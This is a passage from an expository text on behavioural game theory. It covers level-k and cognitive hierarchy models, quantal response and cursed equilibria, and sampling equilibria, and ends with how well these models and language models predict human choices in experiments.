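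level she plays = the smaller of her own depth and her opponent's supposed depth + 1

Suppose a player in the 11–20 game values the effort of her first five steps of reasoning at 2, 6, 15, 40 and 100 shekels, and the benefit of each step at the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 20 she takes three steps, and with a bonus of 80 she takes four. If she thinks her opponent reasons at least as far as she does, she requests 17 for the smaller bonus and 16 for the larger. If she thinks he stops after one step, she expects him to request 19, so she requests 18 in both cases, even though the larger bonus makes her think more.

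Alaoui and Penta tested the model on students in Barcelona with a version of the 11–20 game. They divided the students into groups with different reputations for this kind of reasoning, such as science and humanities students, and varied the opponent's group and the bonus. Requests were generally lower when the bonus was four times as large and higher against opponents the students had reason to think less sophisticated.

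Other findings suggest the same thing. Camerer and colleagues estimated that τ was about twice as high in a guessing game played for $4 a round as in one played for $1, although only 14 people played for the larger prize. Two later studies found that people at higher levels take longer to decide, as they would if each step took effort.

The model can explain why a person's level changes between games, since a step that is easy in one game may be hard in another. But nobody can observe how much effort a step takes, and a researcher who can assume a different amount for each game could explain any pattern of levels. The experiments with different stakes are more convincing because the game, and so presumably the effort each step takes, stays the same while the value of the step changes.

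### Level-k behaviour and level-k thinking

A player who asks for 18 may be unable to reason any further, or she may have reasoned much further and decided that her opponent would not. The newspaper readers who worked out the equilibrium and then entered 6 were clearly doing the latter. Jin raised this problem in a 2021 paper, *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* Choices alone cannot answer that question, because they don't show what a player believes or how she came to believe it.

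Gill and Rosokha addressed half of the problem in October 2026 by using people's stated beliefs as well as their choices. Their game was a prisoner's dilemma with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. If level-k reasoning is applied to each round separately, every player above level 0 refuses to cooperate, so choices don't reveal a player's level. Gill and Rosokha applied it to whole plans instead. At the start of each game, 394 students at Purdue University chose one of ten plans, such as always refusing or copying the opponent's previous move. In the first and last of 25 games, they also estimated what share of the other students would choose each plan, and earned more for accurate estimates. A level-1 student thinks that all ten plans are equally common and chooses the best response. A level-2 student expects the others to choose as level-1 students do.

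Two students who both planned always to refuse show why it is useful to ask about beliefs. One was certain that everybody else would do the same, which fits level 2. The other expected half of the students always to refuse and half to cooperate at first and punish each refusal twice, which fits neither level 1 nor level 2. A level 1 student, who thought all ten plans equally likely, could also have planned always to refuse.

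Few students' answers fitted either level exactly, so Gill and Rosokha accepted beliefs and plans that fell up to about 11 per cent short of the best possible payoff.

| Students who fit | First game (per cent) | Last game (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 15 | 8 |
| Level 2 only | 20 | 33 |
| Both levels | 35 | 26 |
| Neither level | 31 | 34 |

Experience moved students from level 1 to level 2. Among students who fitted only one level, those who scored higher on a test of reasoning with patterns were more likely to be at level 2, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation. Both findings held when Gill and Rosokha changed the amount of error they allowed. The shares of students at each level are less secure, because they chose the 11 per cent error allowance to make as many students as possible fit exactly one level. They also left out levels above 2, which they thought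 implausible with ten plans to compare, so their classification could not identify students who reasoned further.

Stated beliefs rule out some explanations of how a player reasoned, but they do not identify a single one. A student can expect everyone to refuse because she has worked out what a level-1 player would do, or because she has a low opinion of people. In the last game, she may also have learned to expect refusal from the 24 opponents she had already met.

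## Noisy choices and simplified beliefs about other players

A level-k player carries out her plan perfectly but is wrong about the other players. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but each knows how often the others choose each action, mistakes included. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced this equilibrium as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium. In the most common version, players follow the logit formula, which the theory of rational inattention derives from the cost of information. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). Here λ measures how strongly payoffs affect a player's choice, whereas in rational inattention it was the price of information. If λ is 0, she chooses every action equally often. If λ is very large, she almost always chooses the best response, and the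 equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. In between, she makes a mistake less often the more it would reduce her payoff. With payoffs in cents and λ at 0.05, she picks the better of two actions 62 per cent of the time if it pays 10 cents more, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it pays a dollar more.

### Matching pennies

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a simple test of Nash equilibrium in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). In the test, Rose chooses Top or Bottom while Colin chooses Left or Right. The table shows their payoffs in cents, with Rose's first.

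| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Rose wants to end up in the top left or bottom right corner, and Colin wants to avoid both. If either were predictable, the other could take advantage, so in the Nash equilibrium both choose at random. Rose must choose her probabilities so that Colin expects to earn the same from Left and Right, because otherwise he would always choose the better one. His payoffs don't depend on X, so she should play Top half the time whatever X is. Colin must likewise make Rose expect to earn the same from Top and Bottom, so he should play Left with probability 40/X.

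In a quantal response equilibrium, the players' responses to each other's choice probabilities produce those same probabilities. Suppose X is 320, λ is 0.05, and our first guess is that Rose plays Top 80 per cent of the time. Colin can then expect 48 cents from Left and 72 from Right, so by the logit formula he plays Left 23 per cent of the time. Rose can then expect 105 cents from Top and 71 from Bottom, so she plays Top 85 per cent of the time, which means the guess of 80 was too low.

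| Guess for Top (per cent) | Colin's Left (per cent) | Rose's resulting Top (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 99.8 |
| 80 | 23 | 85 |
| 90 | 17 | 67 |
| 81.8 | 21.9 | 81.8 |

Using each result as the next guess does not work here because the figures end up swinging between about 48 and 100. But a higher guess always gives a lower result, so it is easy to close in on the solution from both sides.

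Goeree and Holt had people play the game once with each of three values of X. The logit columns below use a λ of 0.05 for all three. All figures are percentages.

| X | Nash: Top | Nash: Left | Logit: Top | Logit: Left | People: Top | People: Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| 320 | 50 | 12.5 | 82 | 22 | 96 | 16 |
| 44 | 50 | 91 | 36 | 64 | 8 | 80 |

The Nash equilibrium predicts the choices of people in Colin's position well and those of people in Rose's position very badly. It predicts no change in how often Rose plays Top, but the share went from 8 to 96 per cent. The logit equilibrium gets the direction of both players' changes right. When X is 320, Top is tempting, so Rose plays it more often. Colin responds by avoiding Left, but he makes mistakes too and sometimes plays it, which keeps Top profitable.

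The equilibrium does not account for the full size of the shift. No value of λ takes Top above about 85 per cent when X is 320, or below about 35 per cent when X is 44. The equilibrium also assumes that players know how often others choose each action, which people who played once had no chance to learn. The extreme figures are easier to explain if players reason in a few steps. If Rose thinks Colin is equally likely to choose Left or Right, Top is worth 180 cents to her and Bottom 60, and if Colin foresees this, he chooses Right.

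In other games, noise can move choices far from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose two travellers each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the one who claimed more also pays a penalty to the other. With a penalty of 5, someone who expects a claim of 300 does best to claim 299, which brings her 304. The same reasoning applies to 299 and every lower claim down to 180, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180. This is also the only equilibrium when the penalty is 180. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, about four in five people claimed 180 when the penalty was 180, but about four in five claimed 300 when it was 5. When the penalty is small, claiming too much costs little, so people often do it, and their high claims make high claims more profitable for others. For some versions of this game, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and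 Palfrey, 2005) reports that the logit equilibrium puts nearly all claims at the opposite end of the range from the Nash equilibrium.

### The objection that it can fit anything

The logit formula assumes that each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every action and takes the action with the highest total, with all errors drawn independently from one particular distribution. McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition allows many other distributions, as long as the errors average zero. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that data from a single game cannot refute this general theory. If the errors for different actions can have different distributions, or can depend on one another, any behaviour in which people choose every action at least occasionally fits some choice of errors.

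Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with one person choosing between options worth 1 and 2. Suppose she always values the better option correctly. Nine times in ten she overvalues the worse one by 2, and the tenth time she undervalues it by 18. Her errors average zero, but she chooses the worse option 90 per cent of the time.

They responded to an early draft of the objection by putting conditions directly on behaviour. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, players choose every action with positive probability, and these probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. If one action's expected payoff rises and the others' stay the same, players choose it more often. They also choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than those with lower ones, unlike the person in the example.

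In matching pennies with X at 320, these conditions exclude about four fifths of all possible combinations of choice frequencies. If Rose played Top less than half the time, Left would pay Colin more than Right, so he would play Left more than half the time. But then Top would pay Rose more than Bottom, so she would play Top more than half the time, a contradiction. She must therefore play Top more than half the time. Colin must play Left less than half the time but more than 12.5 per cent, since otherwise Top would not pay Rose more than Bottom. The observed frequencies, 96 per cent for Top and 16 per cent for Left, satisfy the conditions, as do those observed with X at 44. If people respond to expected payoffs in the same way in all three games, Rose must also play Top more often as X rises, and she does.

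Comparing games in this way requires assuming that errors don't change with the payoffs. Haile and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since people might well make larger errors about larger sums. But without some link between the errors in different games, comparing the games tests nothing. They point out that researchers who used the logit version usually estimated a new λ for each variant of a game, and that a fixed λ had done poorly in one comparison across different games. One of their proposals needs a weaker assumption. The experimenter removes one of a player's options in a game where this cannot affect what the others do, and each remaining option must then be at least as likely to be chosen as before.

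Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, tested the theory on many matching-pennies games with different payoffs. They assumed that each person's utility for money and distribution of errors stayed the same across games, but let both take almost any form. The test rejected quantal response for 30 per cent of participants under these assumptions, compared with 70 per cent under the usual ones, that people care only about average winnings and make logit errors. Flexible assumptions make a theory easier to fit, but the test could still reject it, and did so almost every time for simulated level-k players. The logit formula fitted badly because people made more very small and very large errors than it predicts, and fewer of middling size, and were biased towards whichever action was at the top of the screen.

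Some apparent errors may also reflect risk aversion. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that a quantal response model explained choices in a range of such games very well once it allowed for risk aversion. The estimated risk aversion was similar across games and close to estimates from auctions and lotteries, which makes it more credible than an adjustment that worked only for these games.

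### Cursed equilibrium and the winner's curse

People also make systematic mistakes. Suppose a used car is for sale at $1,000. Half of such cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone, and half are good, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which kind this one is. The seller will sell a lemon at that price but not a good car, so the buyer should refuse. A buyer who overlooks this thinks the car is worth $1,500 on average, and buys a lemon.

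Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this oversight into a general model. Each player knows how often the others take each action, but underrates how far their actions depend on what they privately know:

believed behaviour = χ × average behaviour + (1 − χ) × actual behaviour given what they know

The number χ (chi) runs from 0, which gives the standard equilibrium, to 1, where a player is fully cursed and sees no connection. In the example, a buyer thinks the seller will sell a good car with probability χ/2. The car then seems worth 1,500χ dollars, so she buys if χ is above two thirds.

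William Samuelson and Max Bazerman tested a richer version in 1985. A company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, who knows the exact amount. The buyer doesn't know it and considers every amount in that range equally likely. The company is worth 1.5 times as much to her as to the owner. She makes one bid, and the owner accepts if it exceeds his value.

A sale would always benefit somebody, and yet the best bid is 0. Suppose she bids 60. The owner accepts only if his value is below 60, so the companies she gets are worth 30 to their owners on average and 45 to her. She loses 15 on each. In general, a bid of b buys companies worth 0.75b to her on average, and the owner accepts it with probability b/100, so her expected result is

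(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400

A fully cursed buyer knows that the owner accepts a bid of b with probability b/100, but thinks this has nothing to do with the company's value. She therefore expects any company she buys to be worth 75, the average over all companies, and maximises

(b/100) × (75 − b)

She bids 37.5 and expects to gain about 14, but she loses about 3.5 on average. Even a slight curse makes her overbid, and with χ at 0.2 she bids almost 19.

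Most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects bid between 50 and 75, more than a fully cursed buyer would. When another team had people play 20 times and told them their results after each round, the average bid fell only from 57 to 55. Noise cannot explain these bids if people have correct beliefs. A higher bid always has a lower expected payoff, so in a regular quantal response equilibrium lower bids must be more common, and at most about a third of bids could lie between 50 and 75. Cursedness does not fully explain the bids either. Perhaps many buyers simply aimed for a price between the company's average value to the owner, 50, and its average value to them, 75.

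A later experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman is better evidence for the curse, because it included a case in which cursed buyers bid too little. The company was again worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller, but the range of values varied.

| Owner's value between | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 and 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
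| 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the last row, a buyer should bid enough to get every company. A cursed buyer bids less because she does not see that a higher bid would also get her better companies. Actual bids were close to the best bid only where the curse makes no difference. Elsewhere they differed from it in the direction the curse predicts, by slightly more than a fully cursed buyer's bid would.

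In auctions, this error causes the winner's curse, in which the winner pays more than the object is worth. In 1983, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars that each held $8.00 in coins to students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The highest bidder tends to be the person who has overestimated the most, and a careful bidder would allow for this by bidding well below her estimate.

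Eyster and Rabin's model predicts that cursed bidders sometimes bid too much and sometimes too little. In an experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel, two bidders each received a private number between 1 and 4, and the object was worth the sum of the two numbers. In the standard equilibrium, each bids twice her own number. A fully cursed bidder adds 2.5, the average of the other's possible numbers, to her own. So she bids 3.5 instead of 2 if her number is 1, and 6.5 instead of 8 if it is 4. Inexperienced bidders bid about 2.95 plus their own number, so they also overbid with low numbers and underbid with high ones. But some bid more than the object could have been worth, which no degree of cursedness explains.

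Eyster and Rabin found that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the experiments they examined better than the standard equilibrium, except in one condition of one experiment. The model also has implausible consequences. If the company were worth 10 per cent less to the buyer than to the owner, no sale could benefit both, but a fully cursed buyer would still bid 22.5.

### Lumping situations together

The cursed buyer treats all owners alike, whatever their companies are worth. People may simplify in the same way when they predict what someone will do at different stages of a game. *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Jehiel, 2005) models players who group the situations in which others act into analogy classes and learn only the average behaviour in each class. They then choose their best response as if the others behaved that way in every situation in the class.

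He applied the idea to the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passes. Suppose there are ten turns, with Rose moving on the odd ones and Colin on the even ones. Whoever takes on turn k gets k + 1, and the other player gets k − 1. If both players always pass, Rose gets 12 and Colin gets 10. On turn 10 Colin should take, because he then gets 11 instead of 10. By the same backward reasoning as in the prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, Rose should take on turn 1, which gives her 2 and Colin nothing.

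Now suppose that each player puts all of the other's turns in one class. If both pass until turn 10, Colin passes on four of his five turns, and Rose knows only that he passes 80 per cent of the time. On turn 9 she can take 10 for certain. If she passes, she expects

0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 11.4

so she passes, and her reasons for passing are just as good on earlier turns. Colin sees that she always passes, so he passes until turn 10 and takes 11. Each player's belief about the other's average behaviour is correct, and the pattern can continue indefinitely. Rose's mistake costs her 1 on turn 9, but both players do far better than if they had reasoned perfectly.

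This result depends on the classes. Rose would take on turn 1 if she and Colin treated every turn separately. Eyster and Rabin see this dependence as a disadvantage compared with their own model, though not a serious one, because economists already rely on judgement when they decide what players know and want. How a theory might explain the classes instead of assuming them remains an open problem, which Jehiel (2026) discusses in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*. Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, extended the approach to private information, where fully cursed equilibrium is the case in which a player puts everything the others might know into one class. They showed that such players may bet against each other even though one can win only what the other loses.

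### Equilibrium from small samples

A player who knows nothing about the others, or even about how their actions affect her, can still learn by trying her options. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, give the example of someone who has just moved to a town and needs a route to work. She tries each road once and then always takes the one that was quickest. She may reject the best road because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. Once she settles on a route, she adds to the traffic that the next newcomer meets.

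In a sampling equilibrium, the share of newcomers who settle on each action equals the share of people already using it. Suppose pairs of stallholders meet at fairs, and each sells either ice cream or sandwiches. An ice cream seller earns 2 if her rival also sells ice cream and 4 if her rival sells sandwiches. A sandwich seller earns 3 if her rival sells ice cream and 1 if her rival also sells sandwiches. Each newcomer tries both goods once, against different rivals.

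Let s be the share of stallholders who sell ice cream. A newcomer prefers ice cream unless she met a rival selling ice cream on both occasions, in which case she earned 2 from ice cream and 3 from sandwiches. In equilibrium, therefore,

s = 1 − s²

which gives s = 0.62. In the Nash equilibrium in which everyone mixes in the same way, it is 0.75. At 62 per cent, ice cream earns 2.76 on average and sandwiches 2.24, so the 38 per cent who sell sandwiches have drawn the wrong conclusion from their samples. More trials help slowly. The share selling ice cream is 64 per cent if newcomers try each good twice and 66 per cent if they try each three times, and it approaches 75 per cent as the number of trials grows.

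Small samples can even lead people to choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever other people do. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people own two books each. A book is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person. Each person decides how many to give away, with no promise of anything in return. Keeping both is always best. But someone who gives away both books on a day when her partner does the same ends up with books worth 6 to her. If she keeps both on a day when her partner gives nothing, she has books worth only 2, and she concludes that giving is better. In one equilibrium nobody gives anything, but in another 52 per cent give no books, 28 per cent give one and 20 per cent give two.

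Behaviour can settle at an equilibrium like the second one, in which some people keep using inferior actions. Sethi (2000) showed this in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* by modelling how the shares change over time as people sample and choose. A quantal response player also uses inferior actions, but only by mistake, since she knows each action's average payoff. The generous book owner instead chooses the action that did best in her own experience.

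## How well the models predict what people do

Level-k reasoning, the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response each explain some choices that the Nash equilibrium gets wrong, but explaining choices already observed is a weak test. Cross-validation, which Gigerenzer and his colleagues used to compare strategies for inferring facts about the world, is a better one. A researcher sets a model's parameters, such as λ or τ, using some of the data and then checks its predictions against the rest. The researcher can hold back some people's choices in every game or, for a harder test, hold back whole games.

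### The room for improvement

A model's error on new data means little by itself. People in the same situation choose differently, so even the best possible prediction is often wrong. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore proposed a measure called completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a model captures:

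completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

Suppose a naive guess has an error of .25, the model .15 and the best possible prediction .12. The model reduces the error by .10 out of a possible .13, so it is 77 per cent complete. Measured against perfect prediction, with an error of zero, it would seem only 40 per cent complete.

To estimate the lowest prediction error a model could achieve, a researcher needs many people's answers to the same problem. If a hundred people have priced a gamble, their average price is about the best prediction of the next person's price, unless the researcher also knows something about that person.

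In one study, people made up sequences of eight coin tosses, and Fudenberg and colleagues predicted the last toss from the first seven. Always predicting a 50 per cent chance of heads gave an error of .25, and the better of two theories reduced it only to .2492. The lowest possible error was .2441, so most of the theory's error was unavoidable. The theory was 14 per cent complete, meaning that it achieved 14 per cent of the possible reduction in error.

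### Choices between gambles

The leading alternative to expected utility is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed. It values gains and losses separately and replaces each probability with a weight. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues fitted,

weight = 0.5 × p^0.525 / (0.5 × p^0.525 + (1 − p)^0.525)

A probability of 5 per cent gets a weight of about 10 per cent, 50 per cent gets 33 per cent, and 95 per cent gets 70 per cent. A 50 per cent chance of winning 20 is then worth about 7, and a 5 per cent chance of winning it is worth about 2, twice its expected value.

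Fudenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 8,906 prices that 179 students in Zurich had put on 50 gambles. Each price was the lowest certain payment that the student would prefer to the gamble.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (the naive guess) | 103.8 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 99.7 | 11 |
| Prospect theory | 67.4 | 95 |
| Average price of the same gamble | 65.6 | 100 |

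Better predictions would need information about the students as well as the gambles. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by the prices they gave for five of the gambles, the lowest possible error fell to 55.5, and prospect theory still achieved about 95 per cent of the possible improvement. But every gamble had only two outcomes, and prospect theory may do less well on more complicated ones.

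Open competitions are another way to test theories on new choices. Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth published the results of one set of experiments, invited other researchers to predict a second set, and reported the outcome in 2010. When people read a full description of each gamble, a version of prospect theory with random errors predicted best. When people learned what the options paid by trying them, in the winning models they relied on small samples, like Osborne and Rubinstein's newcomer choosing a road. A simple rule won for choices from experience, but not for described gambles, which the priority heuristic was meant to explain. In a later competition, reported by Erev and colleagues in 2017, the best entries were variants of the organisers' own model. In that model a person combines each option's average payoff with a few outcomes that she imagines, with a bias towards the worst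 outcome, for example.

Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles for a study published in 2021. A neural network, a flexible program that learns patterns from examples, predicted these choices better than prospect theory did, so the theory misses systematic patterns in how people choose. The researchers then used networks to search for a better theory that people could still interpret. In the best one, the way a person values money and weights probabilities depends on the pair of gambles.

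### First plays of a game

Researchers usually compare models of how people play games on first plays, the choices people make before they have seen any results. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten earlier experiments covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They held back whole games for testing and scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices people made.

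Nash equilibrium had to be modified before it could be compared with the other models, because in 82 per cent of the games somebody chose an action that has zero probability in every equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore let players choose at random some of the time, which in the best-fitting version was well over half the time. The modified model still predicted worse than the others in nearly every experiment. On the pooled data, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy performed almost equally well and better than quantal response equilibrium, but in five of the ten experiments quantal response equilibrium did better than both. The best model overall was quantal level-k, in which players reason in a few steps and make errors less often when those errors would reduce their payoff more.

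The fitted model put about 32 per cent of players at level 0, although most researchers assume that there are few or none. Level-2 players also seemed to think that level-1 players made far more errors than they actually did. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that this made up for the model's failure to let level-2 players expect some level-0 players too. They gave players the beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy instead, and a model with two adjustable numbers then predicted better than the original with five. On average, it gave the choices people made about 20 per cent more probability than random guessing would.

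Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, took on the easier task of predicting only the most common choice in each game. They used 486 games with three actions per player. Experimenters had designed 86 for earlier studies, and 200 had random payoffs. The other 200 came from a program that searched for games in which a risk-averse form of level 1 would fail.

| Prediction (per cent correct) | Earlier experiments | Random games | Games built to defeat level 1 | All games |
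|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Nash equilibrium | 42 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| Level 1 | 72 | 87 | 36 | 64 |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79 | 92 | 38 | 68 |
| Decision tree | 77 | 86 | 67 | 70 |

The cognitive hierarchy has no row of its own because, once fitted, it always predicted the level-1 choice. The decision tree is a series of questions about a game that a program learned from the data. In nine of the earlier games the tree was right and level 1 was wrong. In these games the level-1 action had the highest average payoff, but another action had a slightly lower average and less variable payoffs. In one game, the level-1 action paid 43, 91 or 11, depending on the opponent, for an average of 48. Another action paid 47, 51 or 28, for an average of 42. Thirty per cent of people chose the first and 51 per cent the second. Fudenberg and Liang therefore added risk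 aversion to level 1, and the revised model did slightly better than the tree.

In the games designed so that people would often not choose the action with the highest average payoff, they often chose the equilibrium that was best for both players. In one game, both players get 90 if both choose the first action, but the second action has a slightly higher average payoff, and 72 per cent of people chose the first. A rule that always predicts the equilibrium best for both players was right in 65 per cent of these games but only 38 per cent of the earlier ones. Fudenberg and Liang then trained a program to choose between this rule and the highest-average-payoff rule based on a game's features, and this combination was right in 79 per cent of all the games.

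A model's ranking therefore depends heavily on which games the researcher picks, and so does its completeness. Fudenberg and colleagues used the same 486 games to predict each person's choice. The cognitive hierarchy model was 68 per cent complete for games in which no action was always worse than another, and 97 per cent for the 175 games in which one action had a much higher average payoff than the rest.

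### What neural networks add

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They had 4,673 people play 20 games each against changing opponents, with two actions per player and no results shown until the end. This gave 93,460 choices in 2,416 games, counting each payoff table twice, once from each player's side. They trained a neural network to predict choices from the payoffs alone and used its error as the benchmark for 100 per cent completeness.

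| Model | Completeness (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5 |
| Level 1 with errors | 77.5 |
| Level 1 with errors and risk aversion | 82 |
| Level 2 with errors, risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's errors | 86 |
| The same, with the amount of error depending on the game | 96 |
| A mixture of levels, all depending on the game | 97 |

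The first figure overstates the accuracy of the Nash equilibrium. The other figures average two measures of accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues used only one for the equilibrium because it did worse than random guessing on the other. All the figures may also be too high, because the benchmark is a network and a better one might predict more.

The large gain came from letting the amount of error vary between games. Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to set λ, the parameter that controls error, from each game's payoffs, and kept the rest of the theory. Haile and colleagues object to estimating a new λ for every game. This method avoids that objection because the network also sets λ for games it was not trained on, where its predictions can be wrong.

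People responded less reliably to payoffs when, for example, the payoffs varied widely or the equilibrium took more steps to find. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games. People took longer over the games it rated as more complex and were less sure of their choices, but the correlations were weak (.23 and .24). The features explained only about a third of the variation in the network's estimates of error.

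A network may predict well by reasoning about opponents or by using a shortcut, and d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) designed *ElementaryNet* to separate these possibilities. An earlier network, GameNet, had one part to represent level-0 players and another to represent strategic reasoning, but they proved that the level-0 part could do strategic reasoning by itself. They replaced it with a part that cannot, because it reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to one number, such as their sum or difference, before it looks for patterns. To reason strategically, a player has to use her opponent's payoffs to predict his choice and her own to respond to it. The new part cannot do both, because an outcome that pays her 8 and him 2 has the same sum as one that pays her 2 and him 8.

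D'Eon and colleagues trained the networks on 366 games with 26,553 choices and tested them on games they had held back. ElementaryNet alone predicted worse than a cognitive hierarchy model with errors, which has only two adjustable parameters. Adding one level of strategic reasoning made it as accurate as GameNet. Adding two or three levels made its predictions worse, perhaps because the larger models overfitted.

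### Language models as stand-ins for players

Some researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to predict how people will play. Manning and Horton instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths and fitted a mixture of them to the 11–20 game. To test the mixture, they drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium. Copies given instructions unrelated to reasoning, such as to act like a particular historical figure, could match people's choices in one version of the 11–20 game but not in others.

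Manning and Horton had to supply the spread of reasoning levels themselves, and other studies suggest why. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested one family of models in six sizes. Each model reasoned at a single level that depended on its size, whereas people in the guessing game reasoned at several different levels. Making a model's answers more random spread them out but did not reproduce this mix of levels. Teo also tested the models in a game in which players pay into a shared pot over ten rounds. People contribute less over time, but the models' contributions stayed steady or rose. Teo cites a 2025 study in which leading models guessed about 18 in the guessing game, compared with 37 for people.

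*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted the cognitive hierarchy to six models' choices in 15 games and found average levels between 0.4 and 1.2. Each model's level hardly changed from one opponent to another. The study had no human players for comparison, and its games differ from Teo's, so the low averages do not contradict the low guesses of 18. All three teams used models from 2024. If larger models reason further, as Teo found, newer ones may resemble people even less unless researchers tell them how far to reason.

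### Accuracy and mental process

A model can predict choices well without describing how people make them. Someone who adds up her own payoffs for each action, and never thinks about her opponent, makes the same choice as a level-1 player in every game. Both need to look only at their own payoffs, so recording which payoffs they look at would not distinguish them either.

Most of these models also predict the average of a group. That average is the same whether each person chooses the first action 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of people always choose it and the rest never do.

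A flexible model may also score well because it could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends reporting completeness alongside restrictiveness. To measure restrictiveness, a researcher generates many random patterns of behaviour, fits the model to each, and works out how much of the naive error remains on average. *Theory as data compression* (2026) treats the two measures as complements. A model that fits real choices well and random ones badly has captured something particular to people. Because prospect theory has four adjustable numbers, its 95 per cent is harder to interpret without this check, as Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledged.

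*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring every version a theory allows, not only the one that fits best. Suppose a theory allows two versions, equally likely in advance, with errors of .15 and .23, and that the naive error is .25 and the lowest possible error is .12. The better version is 77 per cent complete, but the theory as a whole, with an average error of .19, is only 46 per cent complete.

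*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds a third quality, portability, which is how well a model fitted in one setting predicts in another. According to the paper, economic models will probably be less accurate than machine learning but more portable. However, the games built to defeat level 1 show that a simple model can also predict poorly in new settings.

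A model's failed predictions can be more informative about how people think than its successful ones. ElementaryNet predicted poorly without strategic reasoning, which is evidence that many people consider what their opponents want, at least in these games. This does not show that people reason in levels, because a different kind of strategic reasoning might have improved the predictions as much.
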